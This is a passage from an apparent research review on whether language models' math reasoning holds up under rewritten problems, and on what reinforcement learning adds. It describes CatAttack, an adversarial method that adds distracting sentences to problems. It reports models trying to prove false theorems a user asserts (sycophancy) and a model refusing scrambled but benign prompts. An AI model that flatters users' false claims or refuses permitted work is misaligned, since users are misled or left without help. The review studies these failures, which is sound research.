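Here τ is the standard deviation of the true drop across problems, and w is the average of s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. If τ is 0.2 and w is 0.1, detecting an average drop of five points takes the following numbers of problems.

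| Attempts at each version | Problems needed | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 753 | 1,506 |
| 8 | 204 | 3,264 |
| Unlimited | 126 | Unlimited |

Adding new problems is therefore more useful than repeating old ones. Under these assumptions, a 100-problem test can't reliably detect a general five-point drop, no matter how many times we run it.

Results on single problems are even easier to misread when researchers look for the largest drop. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and calls the success "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any of seven kinds of rewrite. If a model solves every version 90% of the time and makes ten attempts at each, a perfect score on the original still has a 40% chance of being labeled spurious, because three misses on any one rewrite are enough.

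Even a large drop on a single problem may be due to chance. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists a problem on which the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70% to 20% after an expert edited the text. If each figure came from ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

### GSM-Symbolic and new numbers

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. They filled each template with 50 sets of new names and numbers, then compared 25 models' final answers on the old and new versions. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data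 and cannot reason logically.

The statistics support a much narrower conclusion. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the new versions. Because there were only 100 original problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 88.0% score is wide, from about 80% to 93%, and includes 82.1%.

The new problems also had larger numbers. In one template about a child's toys, the original total was 62, but the new totals range from 100 to 500, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Based on Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on simple addition, the post estimates that the larger numbers alone would lower the model's accuracy on this template by 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points. One template can't represent all 100, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez,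 2026) found that numbers were larger across the dataset.

Długosz and colleagues also retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. With only 100 templates, the test could have missed a small drop in the other 12. If no model had been sensitive to the changes, we would expect about one significant result among the 20 by chance, not eight. Some small models probably had a real weakness, but the results don't support a general claim about language models.

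Stronger models handled new numbers well even on harder problems. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students modify 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high school contest problems. One set of modifications mostly changed the numbers, and the original method still worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems and 95.0% on these versions, and o1-preview scored 87.8% on both.

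Some weaker models seemed to have memorized the original problems. On the altered versions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% for problems from MATH's training split, but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% for those from its test split. Harder arithmetic can't easily explain a drop that appears only on the training problems. Similarly, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score in Lean fell most on rewritten versions of problems it had trained on.

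In harder mathematics, changing a number can change steps of the solution as well as the answer. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) includes versions of Putnam questions whose new constants have this effect.

### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%, when they added a clause to a problem that seemed relevant but should not have affected the answer. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

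*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. One rejected clause gave an item's price last month as €12, which left some doubt about which price to use. One accepted clause described a discount on purchases larger than the one in the question. On the 117 problems with irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

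The drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so newer models can't be the whole explanation for the improvement. Ambiguous clauses probably caused much of the original drop. We can't confirm this without Apple's clauses, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. A second reviewing model disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many borderline clauses and kept 36% of them, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

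Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any problem. In their method, CatAttack, a language model revises an addition to a problem for up to 20 rounds, stopping if DeepSeek V3 answers incorrectly. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems (35%). Chance errors could account for that figure, because if V3 erred on 2.1% of attempts regardless of the addition, it would err at least once in 20 attempts 35% of the time.

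The researchers picked three sentences that seemed to cause errors across different problems and added them to 225 other problems. The sentences were advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model as V3. R1 gave a wrong final answer to 1.5% of the problems without added sentences. At least one of the three sentences led to a wrong answer on 4.5% of the problems, or about ten.

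Rajeev and colleagues describe this as a threefold increase, but testing three sentences also gives the model three chances to fail. If errors were independent, three attempts at the plain problem would include at least one mistake 4.4% of the time. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, which would make the real figure lower, so the sentences may still have had some effect.

The results for single sentences avoid this problem. The wrong guess of 175 doubled R1's error rate, so a user's mistaken suggestion may do some harm. The cat fact left R1's error rate unchanged and raised that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by only 24%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

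### Renamed variables

To test renaming on harder problems, Hao and colleagues used all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. They replaced the variable names in four ways. In a problem about the shape of a buoy, the volume V became `surfacearea` in a misleading version and `mnbvcxza` in a garbled one. They also moved each problem to a new setting while trying to keep the same proof plan. Eighteen models attempted every version once. A language model graded the solutions, including full proofs for the 803 problems that asked for them. The table shows four of the stronger models.

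| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Misleading names | Garbled names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 43.0% | 38.5% | 40.4% | 29.1% |

Misleading and garbled names lower these models' scores by one to six points. The mathematics is the same, so this is true instability, though mild. People would probably make more mistakes too if the volume in a formula were named `surfacearea`.

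Hao and colleagues also report that, after renaming, the typical model missed 40% of the problems it had solved in the original version. Most of this could be sampling noise, because each model had only one attempt at each version. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will miss it on 40% of second attempts, whether or not the names change. Overall accuracy changed little because models also solved nearly as many problems that they had missed in the original version.

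A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, suggests that the gap has not closed. Of the 100 problems sampled, 85 had usable results for both versions, and on those, garbled names lowered the model's score from 58.8% to 47.1%. If garbling had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But the evidence is weak, because this was the largest drop among the four kinds of renaming and the other three were not statistically significant.

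Renaming leaves the formulas intact, whereas a substitution can disguise them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how experts replaced positive numbers x, y and z in an olympiad problem with a + b − c, b + c − a and c + a − b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. The same substitution turns the standard inequality

(x + y)(y + z)(z + x) ≥ 8xyz

into

abc ≥ (a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b).

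The two inequalities are equivalent, but someone who knows the first may not recognize it in the second. A model that fails on such a rewrite may have missed the substitution, even if changes in wording don't otherwise affect it.

### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text of problems in 13 ways to make it hard to read. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. Some changes reversed every word, alternated the words of two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt explained how to recover the original. They checked only final answers.

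GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules.

These losses mostly reflect difficulty in reading the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text zigzagged across rows, but 65% when it zigzagged down columns. The problems were identical, so the difference must come from decoding them. The models also had a 32,000-token limit, and unfinished responses counted as wrong, so lengthy decoding left fewer tokens for solving the problem. All the models did relatively well with changes to individual words, which are closer to ordinary rewording.

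### When the old method no longer works

MATH-Perturb also made small edits that ruled out the original solution. In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the new version, the presenters have an order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the new condition and answered 1/12.

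On this set, o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%, and GPT-4o from 67.0% to 39.4%. Inflexibility explains only part of these drops, because the students deliberately made the new problems harder. To separate the two causes, the researchers read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization, such as using the old method where it no longer applied. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

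Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 21 points, while a version trained to reason at length lost 14. This is the study's closest comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning. Google may have changed other parts of the training too, but the result gives no sign that learning to reason made the model more rigid.

The new settings in the Putnam study caused similar drops, even though they were supposed to preserve the plan of the proof. Hao and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a plan in a new setting, and that stronger models are no better at this. But many of the new problems are harder than the originals. For example, the new version of the buoy problem has one cone instead of two. The solver still expresses the surface and volume in terms of the dimensions, eliminates a variable and differentiates, but the best ratio of height to radius is now the solution of a cubic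 equation instead of a simple square-root expression.

The researchers checked whether the new problems were harder by having a language model compare each pair of problems without seeing any test results. It rated 487 of the new problems as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult. On the equally difficult pairs, scores fell by an average of only 3.4 points, compared with a typical drop of 10.3 points on the full set. Renaming the variables in those same 537 problems lowered scores by up to 2.0 points. Solvers probably still have some difficulty with new settings, but it looks much smaller than the full-set drop suggests.

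DeepSeek-V4-Pro did even worse on the new settings, with its score falling from 56.6% to 32.9% on the 76 problems that had usable results for both versions. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Hao and colleagues do not report a separate result for the equally difficult problems in this sample, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to instability.

### False theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests whether models detect that a statement is false when a request to prove it suggests that it is true. GPT-5-mini wrote plausible but false versions of problems from 2025 contests, and a former olympiad medalist reviewed them. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has at least one nonreal root, and the false version asks for a proof that it has none. The final collection has 501 problems, of which 318 ask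 for proofs and the rest originally asked for an answer.

When given a false statement, GPT-5 tried to prove it 28.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to accept whatever a user claims. A panel of five GPT-5-mini runs judged the responses and agreed with human labels in 95% of 240 test cases.

Most models had higher rates on the proof problems, which were also harder, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had a lower rate. The table shows how often models tried to prove false versions of these problems, split by whether they could solve the original.

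| Model | All proof problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.8% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.0% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

GPT-5 was more than twice as likely to accept a false theorem when it couldn't solve the original than when it could. Some of these failures are therefore probably due to limited ability, since a model can't reject a claim if it can't tell that the claim is false. But GPT-5 also accepted a fifth of the false versions of theorems it could prove, and lack of knowledge explains those failures less convincingly.

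Petrov and colleagues argue that models follow the user's belief rather than their own. When they asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time, so the wording of the request strongly affects what the model attempts. The experiment didn't measure whether the proofs were correct, so it doesn't show that the model could identify which statement was true.

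A request to prove a false theorem can also lead models to accept it when they are capable of spotting the error. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before solving the problem lowered its rate of accepting false theorems by 34.4 percentage points. In another experiment, researchers altered the conversation so that the model appeared to have invented the false theorem itself. This had little effect on GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, but weaker models accepted the theorem more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

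The newest models in this study are from late 2025, so it doesn't show whether 2026 models do better. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports a similar failure on SOOHAK, a newer benchmark that checks only final answers. Models confidently answered questions that have no solution. The problem is specific to proofs in ordinary language. A formal prover may waste time on a false theorem, but Lean will reject its attempts.

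### Other problems and partial solutions in the prompt

A model's accuracy can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated, unscrambled AIME problems at once and checked only the final answer to the last one. All five open models became less accurate when they had to solve other problems first. The closed models were less affected, but the researchers tested them only on sequences of four problems because of the cost.

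Part of the decline may come from the limit of 128,000 tokens, since responses that reached it usually had no answer to the last problem. While some of the open models worked on the fourth problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. Attention determines how much a model draws on each part of the text, so this is consistent with distraction, but it does not show that distraction caused the errors. The h1 agent had a similar difficulty with Lean proofs when it went too long without starting a new context.

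Hao and colleagues tested whether a correct partial solution helps a model that has solved a Putnam problem but failed on an altered version. They gave the model the altered version again. In some runs, they also gave it the opening of an expert's solution or of its own earlier solution, with the names changed to match.

When variables were renamed, the model was more likely to succeed if given the expert's opening than if asked again without help. It succeeded only with the opening in 90 cases and only without it in 28. The model's own opening made no clear difference, though it should have helped if the new names had merely led the model away from a good approach. The expert's opening may therefore have helped mostly by making the problem easier. On problems with new settings, even the expert's opening did not help significantly.

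Two 2026 studies cited by Golikov and colleagues found that inserting errors into models' reasoning could derail it. A correct solution to a slightly different problem can also mislead models. When the MATH-Perturb team showed models an original problem and its solution before a changed version that needed a new method, some models missed the difference and followed the old solution.

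## What reinforcement learning changes in a model, and explanations for instability

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing approaches more often, rather than teaching it a general method, its success could depend on whether a problem's wording prompts the right approach. In most experiments so far, training has made models far more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, but has let them solve few new ones. It also makes their attempts more alike, which might make a prover more sensitive to wording, but the few direct comparisons are too small to tell.

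### Giving the base model more attempts

The dispute grew out of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before reinforcement learning (base models) with the same models afterward. The mathematical tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME contest. An attempt counted as a success if its final answer was correct.

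The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Results were similar on programming and visual problems.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 contest problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

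| Training steps | Practiced problems, pass@1 | Practiced problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Early training helped equally with practiced and new problems. But between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose 16.4 points on practiced problems and only 3.2 on new ones, so most of the later learning was specific to the training set.

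Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the average pass@256 drops from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's written solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

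Their evidence that base models catch up is stronger than their evidence that base models pull ahead. When they compared six training algorithms on the same contest problems, models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% on new problems at k = 256. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the score at every k, so the base model's size was not what limited its score.

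### Longer training with ProRL

One reply is that most reinforcement learning stops too early. ProRL, a training method from Nvidia researchers, runs GRPO for much longer and periodically resets the reference model used in the KL penalty, so that the penalty does not keep the model close to its starting point. Its developers argued that base models catch up with the reinforcement-trained model only in fields where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more in other fields.

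Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who included some of ProRL's developers, tested this question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They compared ProRL's second version with its base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The comparison used thousands of attempts on most questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and the base model solved 175 that the trained model never did. In mathematics alone, the counts were 9 and 62.

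A question with a barely detectable success rate can switch between solved and unsolved by luck, but luck would produce roughly as many switches in one direction as in the other. The benefit of training was still large. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, the first version of ProRL solved 96% on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested.

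Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Supervised training kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

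### Lucky guesses

Scores for final answers become unreliable when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. With 8,192 attempts, the most used for mathematics in the ProRL comparison, the chance is 99.97%. A base model whose answers vary more will also make more lucky guesses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024. A small language model judged the reasoning. The team checked the judge's reliability by hand, but it could still have favored the trained model's style.

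They also prove that GRPO rewards correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. For example, if 20% of attempts use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest reach it 10% of the time, the average advantage is +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for incorrect reasoning. But an attempt that reaches the right answer through incorrect reasoning still gets +1.69, the same as one that reaches it through correct reasoning. The theorem also assumes that the model already produces some correct reasoning, so it does not show that training creates new methods.

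Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They found a sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model had answered correctly at least once, and for five of six AIME problems, excluding an ambiguous case. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where the tests are very hard to pass by guessing.

Lean removes the problem of lucky guesses. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. Training clearly helped with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred, the trained prover did worse than the original, so lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation.

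The decline is not inevitable, though. On the same 200 theorems, DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version scored 87.5% with 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the supervised version. DeepSeek has not released its training data, which may include some of those theorems.

### How training reduces variety

He et al. traced the decline to what they call rank bias. For each of the first 800 training theorems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the original model, then checked which had become more likely. GRPO usually reinforced the proofs that were already probable and almost never the rarest ones. The prover wrote fewer different proofs as training went on.

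To counter this, they gave a slightly smaller reward to likely proofs:

r = 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G

for a correct proof, and 0 for an incorrect one. G is the number of attempts, here 32, and the most probable attempt has rank 0. A correct proof therefore earns 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it is the least probable.

In one pass through the training theorems, the original prover solved 7,707 without updates, and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. Adding the new reward and a stronger KL penalty raised the total to 8,023. The ordinary reward did almost as well, at 8,008, when combined with the stronger penalty and two updates per batch instead of one. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend on details of the training procedure rather than being an unavoidable result of learning from reward.

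### Results from 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual tokens behind the improvement. At every point in a solution, they compared the top-ranked next token from a base model with the one from its GRPO-trained version. They used the trained model's token when the two differed, which happened for about 4% of tokens, and otherwise let the base model write the next token as usual. The table shows results on 120 AIME problems for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base.

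| How the solution was written | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, base model's own top pick wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's pick wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement. The trained model began nearly every solution with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the improvement. The base model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how a solution starts.

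The results count against the simplest version of the sharpening view, that training only makes the base model's most likely choices more frequent. Using those choices directly recovered only about half of the improvement. A sampling method that favors whole solutions to which the base model assigns high probability helped somewhat on easier problems but not consistently on the AIME. Copying the trained model's visible habits also failed. When a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" at certain points, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check its work.

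Even so, the base model caught up at 256 attempts, scoring 61.6% against the trained model's 61.4%. The mixture reached 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. In 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model only 3.2.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that training makes complex solutions possible by improving the simple steps within them. Suppose a solution needs ten independent steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. The model would complete the solution about six times in a million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model would succeed 35% of the time. It could already do each step some of the time, but its ability to solve the whole problem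 is new for practical purposes.

The model still has to practice those steps on problems it sometimes solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training is limited because the model gets no reward on problems where every attempt fails, and that a curriculum can overcome this limit. AlphaProof uses the same principle when it trains on easier variants of a target theorem. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the systems that solved open problems in 2026.

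### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly strengthens existing habits, even a meaningless reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training with correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.6 points, according to an early version of the abstract that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in a critical review.

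Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one round. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore stops downward updates to that token at 0.72 but never stops upward ones. A token at 0.02 can reach both limits. As a result, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

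Whether this helps depends on what the model was already likely to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short program as part of its reasoning, without running it. It did this in 65% of its solutions before training and over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by a co-author of the study, reports that the model's accuracy rose as it wrote programs more often. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which have different tendencies.

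Other researchers suspect memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to benchmark problems in the models' earlier training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is. Its researchers believe their training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math, since none of the datasets they used appears in the model's published list of sources. This is weak evidence, because the same problems could have been in other sources.

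Part of the improvement may also come from a low starting score. Chandak and colleagues argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including the random-reward study, understated how well the base models perform with ordinary prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the random-reward team, reports that a prompt with no useful content raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. That gain is about as large as the one from training with random rewards.

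### Five explanations for instability

The explanations below are compatible, and each predicts a different pattern of failures.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training scores each statement separately | A gap between two versions lasts unless practice on one helps with the other |
| Training narrows the prover's habits | Sensitivity to wording grows during reinforcement learning |
| The original wording is familiar | Rewriting does most harm on problems used in training |
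| The prover reads text instead of the proof state | Tree-search provers are more stable than whole-proof provers |
| Some versions are harder to prove in Lean | Unrelated provers fail on the same versions |

GRPO compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same statement. If a prover has success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two equivalent theorems, its average reward is the same as if both rates were 0.5, so the objective doesn't reward closing the gap. The prover may also learn much more from the version it finds easier, because it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

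The objective scores the two versions separately, which explains only why a gap between them might last. Something else must cause the gap in the first place, and separate scoring would do no harm if practice on one version carried over fully to the other.

The loss of variety in a prover's methods during training could make it less stable, because it has fewer alternatives when rewording a problem defeats one method. Suppose that a rewording defeats any given method 30% of the time, independently of the others. A prover with only one method then fails on 30% of rewordings, while one that tries four methods fails on fewer than 1%.

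In the most direct test, Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, from different stages of training, on MathAdv. The last column covers the 30 theorems that experts had rewritten.

| Version | Theorems proved | Multiple-choice questions | Only original solved – only rewrite solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.25% | 53.1% | 0–0 |
| Supervised | 9.1% | 32.5% | 2–2 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 11.3% | 33.9% | 4–2 |

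The change from 2–2 to 4–2 is in the predicted direction, but it is a difference of only two theorems. The base version proved too little for us to judge stability. The clearest sign of narrowing is the drop in scores on multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can identify which theorem or method to use. This drop occurred during supervised training, before any reinforcement learning.

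Results for Goedel-Prover weakly suggest the opposite. One version had only supervised training, and the other was also trained to prefer successful proofs over failed ones, a method related to reinforcement learning. In tests by Olejniczak and colleagues, rewriting lowered the supervised version's score by about one point more than the other's, but the random choice of rewrites could produce a difference of that size.

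The supervised version of Goedel-Prover also failed on almost every doubled inequality in one part of Ineq-Comp, so a prover's methods can be very narrow even without reinforcement learning. In ordinary-language mathematics, the version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained to reason at length lost less accuracy than the standard version on problems where the old method no longer worked. Reinforcement learning reduces variety, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes models more sensitive to wording.

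**Reliance on familiar wording** is the best-supported explanation. Rewriting problems lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2's scores far more on the validation problems it had trained on than on the test problems, and allowing more attempts closed much of that gap. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern when researchers changed the numbers in contest problems. The rewritten problems being harder can't easily explain either result, since that would also lower scores on problems the models hadn't practiced.

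The smaller losses on the test problems might also come from familiarity, because those problems have been public for years and may have been in the models' pretraining data. But familiarity can't easily explain why DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed to prove some theorems in 64 attempts, then proved them every time after they were rewritten in an unfamiliar form.

**Text instead of proof states.** A tree-search prover is unaffected by changes in notation that leave the proof state the same. But most rewrites change the state, and the prover's network reads the state as text, so `n + 1 = m` and `1 + n = m` are different inputs to it. The prover may recover by converting one into the other, but only if the network chooses the right tactic.

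This explanation therefore covers only some of the failures. A tree-search prover also failed on all the doubled inequalities in the same part of Ineq-Comp, although those are new problems, not equivalent versions. Comparing existing provers of the two kinds would not isolate the cause, because they also differ in size and training data. It would be better to train two copies of one model on the same proofs, one in each format, and then test both on the same rewritten theorems.

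A prover may fail on a rewritten theorem because the new version is harder to prove. Two equivalent theorems may need proofs of different lengths in Lean, as the versions with `n + 1` and `1 + n` do, and automatic tactics may handle one arrangement of a formula but not another. If this is the main cause of instability, some rewrites should make a theorem easier, as they sometimes do.

The identical 4–2 splits of six provers in MathAdv fit this explanation, but several of the six are versions of the same model. A stronger test would be whether unrelated provers fail on the same statements in miniF2F-rw, which has many more rewrites.

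A prover's failure on the harder version of a statement is still partly a weakness of the prover, even when the extra step comes from Lean. If a short conversion turns the hard version into the easy one, the prover could make the conversion and then use the proof it can already produce. A large gap in performance between the two versions means that the prover seldom finds the conversion or can't continue from it.

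### Looking inside the model

To test whether a model solves two versions of a problem in the same way, which success rates can't show, researchers can record part of its internal activity on one version and insert it while the model works on the other. If the model uses the same procedure for both, inserting the part that carries an intermediate result should leave the answer unchanged. Inserting the same part from a problem with a different intermediate result should change the answer predictably.

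*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines a model's internals to test whether training with spurious rewards activates memorized answers. The researchers identify particular layers that they believe switch the model from reasoning to recall. To choose problems for these tests, they treated any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as memorized. That partly assumes the conclusion, since the model might instead have started using a better method, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning with code. The tests also do not compare equivalent versions of a problem.

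The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such tests. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and checking whether the predicted answer changes. If the answer hardly changes when most of the reasoning is missing, the reasoning had little influence on it. The paper finds that rewarding correct answers does not by itself ensure that the reasoning affects the answer. Similar written solutions to two wordings of a problem are therefore weak evidence that the model solved both in the same way.

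## Methods that make provers more consistent

Developers can make a prover less dependent on wording by changing its training, or they can leave the model unchanged and have it attempt several versions of each theorem. Both approaches have raised scores. But in the main training experiment, most of the gain came from new problems and little from rewritten ones. Attempting several versions makes a proof more likely but leaves the model as sensitive to wording as before.

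### Rewritten statements as training data

In *EvolProver*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter whole-proof prover on an enlarged collection of Lean problems. One of their programs parses a statement into a syntax tree, which shows how its expressions nest, and applies any of seven rules at each node with a fixed probability. The rules reorder assumptions, apply the commutative, associative and distributive laws and De Morgan's laws of logic, swap the two sides of a symmetric relation such as equality, and turn a < b into b > a. Three of these rules together can turn x(y + 1) = z into z = y·x + x·1.

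The team also had language models invent related problems, either by moving a theorem's logical structure to another area of mathematics or by changing its difficulty. Starting from 70,000 statements, this produced 57,400 that passed the team's checks, and the seven rules expanded these to 96,700. Two stronger provers supplied 50 candidate proofs for each statement. After Lean rejected invalid proofs and the team removed duplicates, 39,200 pairs of statements and proofs remained for training, which was followed by reinforcement learning.

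The table shows scores at 32 attempts on Ineq-Comp, the collection of inequalities and their variants. The ratio is the score on the variants divided by the score on the originals.

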